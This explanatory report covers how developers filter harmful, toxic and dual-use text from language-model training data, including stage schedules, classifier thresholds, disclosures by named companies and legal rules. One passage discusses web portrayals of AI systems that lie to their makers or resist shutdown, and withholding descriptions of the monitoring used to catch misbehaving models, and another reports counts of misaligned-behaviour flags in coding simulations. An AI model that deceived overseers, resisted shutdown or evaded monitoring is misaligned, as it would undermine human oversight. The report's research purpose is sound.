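# Filtering harmful text from language-model training data, and the order in which models see it

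## How training data is collected and used in stages

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. Training adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large collection of text. The information in the finished model and much of its behavior depend on that collection, so developers are selective about it. They remove pages that are duplicated, badly written, unlawful, abusive or dangerous, and train the model on the rest in stages, usually with broad web text first and smaller, more carefully chosen collections later.

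The unit of all this is the token, roughly three quarters of an English word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then shifts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The error at each position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

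loss = −log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

If a model assigns the correct next token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7. If it assigns a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over trillions of positions.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence publishes its models together with their training data. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team treats each token as a label for the text before it. A page containing the sum 2+2=5 then has one wrong label among many right ones, which is why the team keeps machine-written solutions that contain mistakes. By the same reasoning, if a page contains a slur, the slur is the right label at that position, and training makes it more probable. Next-token prediction does not distinguish harmful text from other text, so any correction has to come from the choice of text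 or from a later stage of training.

### Where the text comes from

Current language models rely overwhelmingly on crawled web pages for training data, according to *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), and open projects typically get these pages from the Common Crawl foundation. Common Crawl has been collecting pages since 2008 and holds about 10 petabytes, according to *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025). Developers also add smaller sources. The list in *K2-Horizon* includes Wikipedia, old books, court opinions, patents, research papers, computer code and forums such as Stack Exchange. It also includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which other programs, mainly language models, generated for training.

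Developers discard most raw web text before training. Reflection, an American developer, gives unusually full figures in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It began with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after deleting exact copies. Excluding pages in other languages, these held about 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies reduced that to 53 trillion, rule-based filters to 19.5 trillion, and trained quality classifiers to 9.7 trillion. These three steps removed more than nine tenths of the text, but they targeted repetition and poor quality rather than harmful content. Reflection then added code and scientific documents and repeated some of the better sources, which brought the final mixture to 23.8 trillion tokens, only 40% of it general web text.

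### The stages in outline

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. It trains the model to predict the next token across the whole broad mixture of data, which gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language.

Mid-training, which some developers call annealing, continues the same prediction task on a smaller and more selective mixture. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that after trillions of tokens, more noisy web text teaches the model little, so developers shift toward mathematics, code, instructions and the best of the web. At the same time, they usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the parameters, to let training settle. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) adds that mid-training keeps some general text in the mixture, unlike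 a complete switch to specialised data.

These two stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not behave much like an assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to do so with example answers, data on which of two answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. Developers also teach the model to refuse harmful requests during post-training.

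The three stages differ greatly in size. The table compares the largest K2-Horizon model with two smaller open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. The counts for the two smaller models come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Mid-training tokens | Post-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion of example answers, plus reinforcement learning |
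| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |

Mid-training made up under 3% of the base model's tokens for Olmo 3 and nearly 30% for SmolLM3, so the term covers quite different practices. It can also overlap with post-training. K2-Horizon's mid-training data includes instructions and records of a model using tools, material that was once part of post-training.

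### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

No one can read trillions of tokens, so developers filter them automatically. The crudest tool is a blocklist, which drops any page that contains a listed word or comes from a listed web address. The usual alternative is a classifier, a small model that scores each page. The developer picks a threshold and discards every page on the wrong side of it. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on comments from online forums, gives scores from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) notes that Perspective API's documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's goals.

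The minimum score for keeping a page can matter as much as the classifier that assigns the scores. FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational web pages, keeps 1.3 trillion tokens at a minimum score of 3. At a minimum of 2, it keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of removed pages that should have been removed. Recall is the share of pages needing removal that the filter caught. Suppose 40 pages in a collection of 1,000 are toxic, and a filter removes 50 pages, 30 of them toxic. Its precision is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%. If the filter required stronger evidence before removing a page, it might remove only 20 pages, 18 of them toxic. Precision would rise to 90%, but recall would fall to 45%, leaving 22 toxic pages in the collection. If it required weaker evidence,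 it might remove 150 pages, including 38 of the 40 toxic ones and 112 harmless ones.

The example's proportions are realistic. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to label a sample of three million web pages and estimated that 4.1% of Common Crawl is toxic. When harmful pages are this rare, even a filter that rarely misclassifies a harmless page can remove more harmless pages than harmful ones.

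Whether it is worse for a filter to remove harmless text or to miss harmful text depends on the filter's purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove biology that might help someone build a weapon. They preferred to remove too much, since even a few missed documents might teach the model that material. A developer who is removing insults can tolerate missing some.

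### Four reasons to remove text for what it says

Some text is left out or altered because copying it would be illegal or because it would expose private information, regardless of what a model might later do with it. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes typical precautions taken for a French-led open model. Citing European copyright law, the model's developers left out websites that disallowed Common Crawl's crawler. They also replaced email and IP addresses with random ones.

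Toxicity is commonly defined by tone, as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) repeats this definition. Most filters and studies also count profanity and sexual content as toxic. In practice, a page counts as toxic when a classifier gives it a high score, whether or not a person would find it offensive. Perspective API, for example, is known to flag some neutral text.

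Dual-use knowledge raises the opposite problem, because the writing may be faultless. An article on how a virus spreads between mammals helps vaccine researchers and could help an attacker. The wording doesn't separate the two uses, so a developer has to decide how much legitimate biology to exclude. O'Brien and colleagues avoided deciding where to draw the line by adopting an existing test of biology knowledge as their target.

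The newest reason for filtering concerns text about AI itself. The web contains many portrayals of machines that lie to their makers or resist being switched off, both in science fiction and in research papers that warn about such behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) study the concern that a model told to act as an AI assistant will draw on these portrayals, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Their blocklist for AI-related text flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) treats this kind of filtering as a separate line of work from filtering for dangerous capabilities. It also suggests withholding descriptions of the tests and monitoring that researchers use to catch a misbehaving model.

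A filter built for one of these purposes does little for the others. For example, a toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag a politely worded laboratory protocol, and a list of pathogen names will miss most abusive text.

### Why quality filters remove some toxic text anyway

Most quality filters select text to keep, unlike content filters, which select text to remove. A developer takes text it considers good, such as Wikipedia or books, trains a classifier to recognise similar pages, and drops pages that score poorly. The FineWeb-Edu filter, for instance, imitates a larger language model's ratings of educational value, while another popular filter selects text resembling conversations with GPT-4.

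Such preferences also change the mix of topics and formats in the corpus. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages by topic and format and found that the FineWeb-Edu filter cut entertainment pages from 8.1% of the corpus to 1.6%. It also kept far fewer comment sections than the GPT-4-style filter did. Comment threads often contain abuse, so a filter that keeps fewer of them probably removes a good deal of abuse even without a rule against it.

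A quality score is an unreliable substitute for a content filter. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compared quality and toxicity scores and found them "not well-aligned", with documents that scored high on toxicity having higher average quality than those that scored low. Books explain much of this, because they are well edited but also contain swearing and sex. Reflection tested its quality classifier for *Beam* on hand-picked difficult cases, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, where a classifier can easily confuse the subject with the quality of the writing.

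FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu comes, consists of Common Crawl text filtered with a blocklist of adult sites and several sets of rule-based quality filters. *Towards Safer Pretraining* still labelled 3.9% of FineWeb's pages toxic, only slightly below the figure for the raw crawl. FineWeb has about 15 trillion tokens, so if the pages labelled toxic are of average length, they contain nearly 600 billion tokens.

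### Two meanings of "harder" material

People sometimes describe staged training as saving the harder material for later, where "harder" can mean either more difficult to learn or more harmful. A formal proof is difficult to learn but harmless, whereas a model can easily predict a string of insults even though it is harmful. Instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen may be both difficult to learn and harmful.

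Staging draws on research into curriculum learning, which originally meant training on examples of gradually increasing difficulty or diversity. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers now use the term for almost any deliberate ordering, and they regard mid-training as a coarse curriculum that orders whole mixtures of data rather than individual examples. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes three "curriculum phases" in this sense. The first uses broad web text, books and code for 69% of the tokens, the second uses a mixture richer in mathematics and science, and the third, the last 5%, includes formal proofs and competition mathematics.

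A schedule like this does not by itself determine when a model sees harmful text, and its effect on the timing differs by type of harm. Toxic text probably comes early, because the broad web comes first and developers select mid-training pages partly for low toxicity, according to Mo and colleagues. Dual-use science may be more common later, since the later mixtures contain more technical writing. In the data of O'Brien and colleagues, the biology blocklist caught 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the later stage. The difference is small, but it goes against the idea that each stage is safer than the one before. A developer who wanted a model to learn about harmful things late, once it had some grounding, would have to sort the text by type of harm.

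### The two intuitions in dispute

The argument for filtering harmful text is that a model cannot repeat what was never in its training data. On this view, filtering is the most dependable safeguard available, because post-training only teaches a model to withhold what it has learned, and someone with access to its parameters can train it to stop withholding. The argument against filtering is that a model also cannot recognise material it was never trained on. Without examples of racist abuse in its training data, a model may fail to detect it in a user's message, or may produce something close to it without any sign that the output is unacceptable.

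*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that filtering out toxic pages made models less likely to generate toxic text but also worse at identifying it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models lacked knowledge of dangerous biology but could still use such information when a prompt supplied it.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate about how the two ideas might fit together. A model learns precise facts about a pathogen from a small share of its documents, so removing those documents may leave a lasting gap. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from many kinds of text. Removing the worst examples may therefore mainly make it less able to recognise what it is doing. If this is right, the case for filtering could be strong for dangerous biology but weak for insults, and results from one would be a poor guide to the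 other.

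## What developers say they filter

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they filter the training data for their recent models and remove at least some text because of its content. They name broad categories, such as illegal or violent material, and general methods, such as classifiers, but don't disclose the thresholds they use or how much text their content filters remove. The most specific statement concerns dangerous biology, and OpenAI made it about an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that it released in August 2025.

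Developers describe their filtering in two kinds of document. When they release a model, they publish a system card or model card, mostly to report test results, and usually include a short passage on training data. Since August 2025, European Union law has also required a public summary of training content, which developers write using a fixed template.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model's text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and reports safety filtering of both public datasets and crawled pages. It does not define "safety", which could cover anything from pornography to weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated one day later, covers training data in one sentence, which says that OpenAI filtered the data, "including to reduce personal information", and names no other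 purpose. Given the summary, this omission does not mean that OpenAI did no safety filtering.

The EU template also asks how developers remove illegal content. OpenAI answers that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. Hash-matching reduces a file to a short code and compares it with the codes of known illegal files. It is good at catching copies of known images but can't recognise newly written text, so it matters which methods OpenAI used on which data, and "may include" does not specify this. Microsoft uses similar wording. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, objects to that wording in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) because readers cannot tell whether the company took the step for a particular model.

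OpenAI describes its copyright filtering most precisely. It excludes certain websites that persistently infringe copyright, using a list of piracy markets from the US Trade Representative as a signal. It gives no comparable list or criterion for harmful text.

In the system card, OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes this to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. OpenAI does not say how it changed the pretraining data. It may have removed portrayals of misbehaving machines, added examples of good conduct, or done something else. It also changed later training, so the result doesn't show how much the data contributed.

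Anthropic says less about its filtering. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), it reports several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean scoring pages for quality, harm or both. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports removing illegal content by "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking", again without saying how much it removed. The template ends with an optional field for other information about data processing, where a developer could describe how it filters lawful but harmful text. Anthropic entered "Not applicable", and OpenAI entered "N/A".

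Anthropic's test results suggest that its filtering, whatever it covers, leaves a good deal of dual-use biology in the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, so they learned the same things, but their safeguards differ. Fable blocks high-risk requests, and Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted life scientists. Anthropic asked biology experts to work through weapons scenarios, mostly with an earlier version of the model that had no harmlessness safeguards. Their median rating was that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. The experts also had web search, so some of the useful information may have come from outside the model.

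All the protections Anthropic lists against this threat come after training: classifiers that screen conversations in real time, access controls, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against parameter theft. Anthropic has also experimented with filtering weapons-related text out of pretraining data. The system card's data section does not state whether the pretraining data for Anthropic's released models was filtered this way.

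Google names more specific categories. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, it says it filters out pornographic content, violent content, and content that violates laws on child sexual abuse material, on a case-by-case basis. Google doesn't say which violent content it removes, but the filter presumably doesn't cover every description of violence, since that would remove most military history and crime reporting. None of these categories clearly covers dangerous science.

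It can also be hard to tell which statement applies to which Google model. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for information about training data. For the EU, Google (2026) wrote one summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes image and audio models as well as the later Gemini 3.5 Flash. AI Accountability Lab criticises this practice because models in one family can differ considerably in their training.

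In these passages, none of the three companies distinguishes pretraining data from mid-training data, so readers cannot tell from them whether any company saves some harmful text for a later stage instead of removing it.

### Filtering for dangerous biology

OpenAI's clearest statement about filtering dangerous knowledge is in the model card for *gpt-oss*, its two open-weight models of August 2025. The company writes that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, that target information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI had therefore filtered at least one closed model's training data for weapons knowledge too.

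A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), reports that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets, using about half as much text from them. Downsampling is much blunter than a content filter because it reduces harmless and hazardous documents alike. If 40 documents in a dataset described a hazardous procedure, halving the dataset at random would leave about 20 of them, while a filter with 95% recall would leave two. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that even a few missed documents might teach a model the material, downsampling would do little by itself. OpenAI combined it with the CBRN filters but did not report the filters' precision or recall.

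Developers have good reason to filter training data more strictly for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can screen requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains why these controls fail once the parameters are public: the developer can no longer see how people use the model, anyone with the skills and computing power can fine-tune away its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies. Filtering the training data does not depend on these controls. The Chinese developer Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise in AI safety. It is guidance for developers in general, so it does not show what Z.AI itself filters.

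It is unclear how many other developers filter out dangerous knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said of the large AI companies in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." She cited OpenAI's statements on gpt-oss and GPT-4o as hints that some of them do.

### Beam and other open-weight models

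Reflection describes its filtering in more detail than the larger American companies do. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* reports removing sexual content and personal data from the training text, and leaves the detection of individual harms to future work. The data pipeline therefore apparently has no separate filters for weapons, hate or self-harm, though the quality filters may catch some of this text by accident.

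Reflection relies on later training, including reinforcement learning for safety, to control how Beam handles harmful requests. The company tests the finished model on biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. Averaged across harm categories and turns of conversation, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe the whole model, so they can't isolate the effect of removing sexual content.

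Most open-weight models come with less information about their data. Tse and colleagues note that people often call such models open source even though the release does not include the datasets or the training pipeline. Outsiders can study what these models learned, but they can't see what the developer removed from the data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI companies' disclosures each year, and in 2025 it found that training data "continues to be opaque". Meta's overall score fell by 29 points that year and Mistral's by 37.

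The EU summaries allow a rough comparison of developers in different countries. For *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin has found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them from A+ to F for both transparency and usefulness. Small European projects did best, including the French developer Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Among better-known models, Mistral Large 3 received a C on both counts, Meta's Muse Spark a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ on both. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 also received a D+ for usefulness. The grades cover the whole summary, most of which concerns data sources and copyright, so a low grade is little indication of how carefully a company filters harmful text.

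In early August 2026 the group could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The group's list now also includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, but not Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's published summary for its Grok model lists no measures in the section on illegal content, not even the removal of child sexual abuse material. The law asks companies to describe such measures there, but the omission does not establish that xAI trained on material of this kind.

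The table lists the main disclosures. "Not disclosed" means that the developer didn't give this information in the statements described above, but it may still have done the filtering.

| Developer and model | Categories named | Method named | Stage | Amount removed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | CBRN filters from GPT-4o; downsampling | Pretraining | About half of several biology datasets; not disclosed for the filters | Not disclosed |
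| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "Safety"; illegal content; personal information; piracy sites | Possibly keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers | Before training | Not disclosed | Better alignment, credited partly to data composition |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Not disclosed | Deduplication and classification | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Illegal content | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
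| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Pornographic and violent content; child sexual abuse material | Case-by-case filtering | Data preparation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Reflection, Beam | Sexual content; personal data | Filtering of training text | Pretraining | Over nine tenths of web text, mainly for repetition and low quality | Refusal rates for the finished model only |

### What European law requires

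The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The requirement has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began in August 2026, and AI Accountability Lab reports that the EU's AI Office is now investigating compliance, which could lead to fines.

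The duty mainly serves people who have legal rights over the data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says its purpose is to increase transparency and help people exercise their rights, especially in intellectual property and data protection. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise stresses what copyright holders will learn from the summaries. This focus explains why the template asks about illegal content but has no required question about harmful content more broadly. A developer can therefore answer every required question without revealing whether it filters text that is lawful but can be harmful, such as most insults, virology papers, and stories about machines that deceive their makers.

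The template also has no field for how much text a filter removed. Developers report the total amount of training text by ticking one of three ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI ticked that range for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic ticked it for Claude Opus 5, but a developer with five times as much data as either would tick it too. AI Accountability Lab says most providers name Common Crawl as a source without identifying which of its dated releases they used. Outsiders trying to estimate a filter's effect would therefore lack both the starting text and the filtering rule.

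A general answer can still receive a high transparency score. AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026), which evaluates Google's summary for its open-weight models, gave the section on data processing 90% for transparency, the highest score of any section. The section on public datasets scored about 7%, because Google described kinds of data where the template calls for a list of datasets.

The most informative statement about filtering came from outside this process, in the gpt-oss model card, where OpenAI disclosed its biology filter. AI Accountability Lab lists gpt-oss among 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could find none.

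The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, goes somewhat further. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic state in their summaries that they have signed it. Signatories agree to document how they detect unsuitable data sources, including ones with illegal content, but they give this documentation to regulators on request and need not publish it. For the most capable models, the code also lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a safety measure, though companies may choose other measures.

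### Rules in California and China

California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must state whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. This requirement is broader than the EU's, which is limited to illegal content. But developers can answer in general terms, and they do not have to disclose the categories or quantities of text they removed.

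China regulates training data directly. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee issued basic security requirements for generative AI services, which formed the basis of a national standard the following year. Developers must assess each source before collecting text from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or harmful. Once the training data is assembled, people check a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must pass. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, using methods such as keyword lists and classifiers, and at least 98% of that must pass.

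If 4% of the data is unacceptable, the human check's random sample of 4,000 will usually give an estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of that figure. But the rule limits the proportion of unacceptable text, not the amount. A sample with 160 unacceptable items (4%) would pass, and 4% of a 10-trillion-token collection is 400 billion tokens. If all of that text were about one subject, a model could learn a great deal from it. The test is better suited to keeping a collection broadly acceptable than to removing a particular piece of dangerous knowledge.

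The Chinese requirements also differ in what they count as unacceptable. They list 31 risks, and the first group consists of content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state or damage to the country's image. Discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights come later in the list. A developer who follows the standard therefore filters out political content as well as much of what Western developers would call toxic or illegal.

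Developers can also start from text that an official body has selected. In December 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body with ties to the country's internet regulator, released a Chinese-language corpus for training AI models. Developers who train on such a corpus adopt its publisher's political choices without running a political filter themselves. Critics regard this selection as censorship. Outsiders also have trouble studying it, because the published corpus contains only the text its makers kept.

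## How the filters on open datasets work

Several research groups and companies publish their training text along with the code that selected it, so outsiders can follow a web page through the whole filtering process. Google researchers built the best-known early example, C4, from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Later examples include Dolma and its successor Dolma 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu from Hugging Face, DCLM from a large research collaboration, and Nemotron-CC from NVIDIA. These pipelines share most of their steps but differ in the order and strictness of those steps.

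To see how the filters differ, suppose a general discussion forum has a thread titled "Is it safe to drink on these painkillers?" It has 14 posts, 40 sentences and about 900 words, nine of which are swear words. Most of the replies give sound advice, and a couple are plain insults. One reply does both. It swears, calls the questioner an idiot and warns that the combination can badly damage the liver.

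### Blocking web addresses

Many pipelines check a page's web address first, because a program can then reject the page without reading it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking known risky sites as common but not standardised. Developers often use UT1, a list that schools use to control internet access. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), both people and automated tools add to UT1, and its adult section had about 3.7 million entries. Other sections cover subjects such as gambling and blogs, so developers have to choose which to apply.

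Such lists contain mistakes, and a few mistakes can block many harmless pages. The team behind RefinedWeb, another open dataset, started with a list of 4.6 million addresses, nearly all of them adult sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that the list matched 0.73% of a sample of 832 million pages. The team then inspected every address that had matched more than 4,000 times and found harmless pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms among them. Fewer than 100 sites were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for a significant portion of the blocked pages because each had published so much.

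Some pipelines also look for banned words in a page's web address. *FLUX* (2026) reports how many pages each address check removed in its pipeline. The UT1 list removed 12,057 pages. A search for bad words set off by punctuation removed another 343, and a search for words from a second list anywhere in the address removed 2,545. All the address checks together removed about 0.3% of the tokens.

The painkiller thread would pass most of these checks because it is on a general forum and its title contains no swearing. FLUX would reject it, however, if the forum's domain were on the blocklist under any category.

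### Extracting the text and checking the language

A web page arrives as code, with menus, advertisements and footers around the text. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but Hugging Face found them poorly suited to training and used Trafilatura to extract FineWeb's text from the raw pages. Extraction was one of the most expensive steps in its pipeline. DCLM and Dolma 3 use another tool, Resiliparse. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper on DCLM, notes that Trafilatura removes repeated page elements, such as menus, more aggressively than Resiliparse does.

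The choice of extractor affects which text survives. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compared three extractors and found that running several in parallel can recover substantially more usable text. If an extractor left menus, usernames and signatures in the forum thread, ordinary sentences would make up a smaller share of the text, and the page could fail a later test.

Next, a classifier estimates the probability that the page is in English. C4 requires a probability of at least 0.99, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), while Dolma 3 requires 0.65. The two projects use different classifiers, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but C4's rule is much more likely to remove pages with slang, brand names and misspellings. If the thread scored 0.9, C4 would drop it at this step and Dolma 3 would keep it.

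A language check can remove most of the pages in a web crawl. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), only 24.3% of a sample of raw Common Crawl pages passed DCLM's language check.

### Rules on form

The next group of rules counts things such as words, sentences and symbols. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) lists C4's original rules, which dropped any page with fewer than five sentences and any line with fewer than three words. They also dropped pages containing the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which is common in code but rare in prose. C4 kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, so it would drop forum posts that lacked a final full stop.

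Many later pipelines add rules that DeepMind used to filter the training data for Gopher, its 2021 language model. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German-first model called ELMOD, applies similar rules. They require a document to have a minimum number of words, an average word length within a normal range, and enough common words such as "the" and "of". They also limit bullet points and ellipses. The thread should pass because it is long enough and people wrote it in ordinary sentences.

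Dolma 3 shows how much text such rules remove. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute began with 252.6 billion pages from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. The table gives the share of those pages that each step removed before deduplication.

| Dolma 3 step | Pages removed | Share of the starting pool |
|---|---|---|
| Banned words in the address | 2.3 billion | 0.9% |
| Too short or too long | 103.4 billion | 40.4% |
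| Too many symbols or too few letters | 56.5 billion | 22.1% |
| Too much internal repetition | 32.1 billion | 12.5% |
| Nothing useful left after line edits | 7.1 billion | 2.8% |
| Not English | 6.2 billion | 2.4% |
| Too many questionable sentences | 9.3 billion | 3.7% |

The address check is the only step in the table aimed at harm, and the length rules removed about 45 times as many pages. In the last step, Dolma 3 drops a page if at least 20% of its sentences are questionable, meaning that they have many capitalised words or match a pattern typical of junk text. If four of the thread's 40 sentences were in capitals, the share would be 10% and the thread would pass.

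Most ordinary English pages fail these filters. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, 46.8% of the raw pages that passed the language check survived C4's filters and 33.2% survived FineWeb's. But these rules on form don't check whether a page is accurate. The same study tested 158 documents from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted text meant for AI crawlers. FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of them, and 23 of those were defective. The defective share rose from 70% before filtering to 85% after, but the sample is too small to establish that filtering tends to raise it.

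### Word blocklists

C4 also dropped every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". At least one of the nine swear words in the painkiller thread is almost certainly on the list, so C4 would discard the whole thread, including the medical advice. The rule applies regardless of how often a word appears or why the writer used it. Outside researchers later published a version of C4 made without this filter, which lets others examine what the filter removed.

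A developer can soften the rule by measuring how much of a page is profane. ELMOD's pipeline drops a page only when profane words make up more than a set share of its text, which its developers chose to avoid losing documents with a few isolated swear words. Swear words make up 1% of the thread, so any threshold above that would keep it.

FineWeb adopted C4's rules on form but does not filter the body of a page with a word list. Dolma's developers kept only the punctuation rule from C4, but they also included C4 itself as a source, so part of Dolma has been filtered with C4's word list.

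### Toxicity and sexual-content classifiers

Dolma has the most fully documented toxicity filter among these open datasets. Its developers trained two small classifiers on a public Jigsaw dataset of comments that people had labelled for toxicity (*Dolma*, 2024). One detects hate and the other detects "NSFW" text, meaning sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. Both score individual sentences, and the pipeline deletes each sentence that scores above a threshold but keeps the rest of the page.

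The developers compared two thresholds for the toxicity classifiers. At 0.4, the classifiers removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. At 0.0004, which catches sentences with even a trace of toxicity, they removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Small test models generally did better with the stricter filter, but the developers chose 0.4 because they needed enough text to reach their target of two to three trillion tokens. They also found that their quality, toxicity and duplicate filters mostly removed different text, so each one shrank the corpus further.

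Filtering the thread by sentence would probably remove the two plain insults, as intended. But it might also remove the sentence that warns about liver damage, which contains an insult and swearing, while keeping the politely worded question. A model would then be trained on the question about drinking on painkillers without the bluntest warning against it. A filter that scored the whole page would keep or drop the question and the warning together.

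Dolma has separate filters for text from Reddit, a large discussion site. Its developers excluded 26,123 banned or adult forums, including any forum where more than 10% of posts carried an NSFW tag. They also removed posts marked as over 18, comments with fewer than three votes and comments shorter than 500 characters. The posts in the painkiller thread average about 64 words, or perhaps 350 characters, so if the thread were on Reddit, the length filter would remove most of the replies.

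The developers of InternLM2, a Chinese model, used the most extensive set of harm filters in this comparison. They have described their pipeline but have not released the data. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) lists blocked domains, blocked words, a pornography classifier and a toxicity classifier, all applied before quality filtering. The classifiers score pages for safety, and the pipeline removes those below a threshold. The thread would probably fail either the word check or the toxicity check.

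Dolma 3's web pipeline doesn't use the sentence classifiers from the original Dolma. *Olmo 3* says the pipeline removes spam and adult pages by filtering web addresses. Later steps select pages for form, language, novelty and quality.

### Quality classifiers

DCLM's quality classifier estimates how closely a page resembles a set of good examples. For these examples, its developers used explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms, and machine-written answers to instructions. They set the threshold as a percentile, so whether a page is kept depends partly on the other pages in the pool. To keep the highest-scoring 10% of 1,000 pages, for example, they would use the score of the hundredth-ranked page as the minimum.

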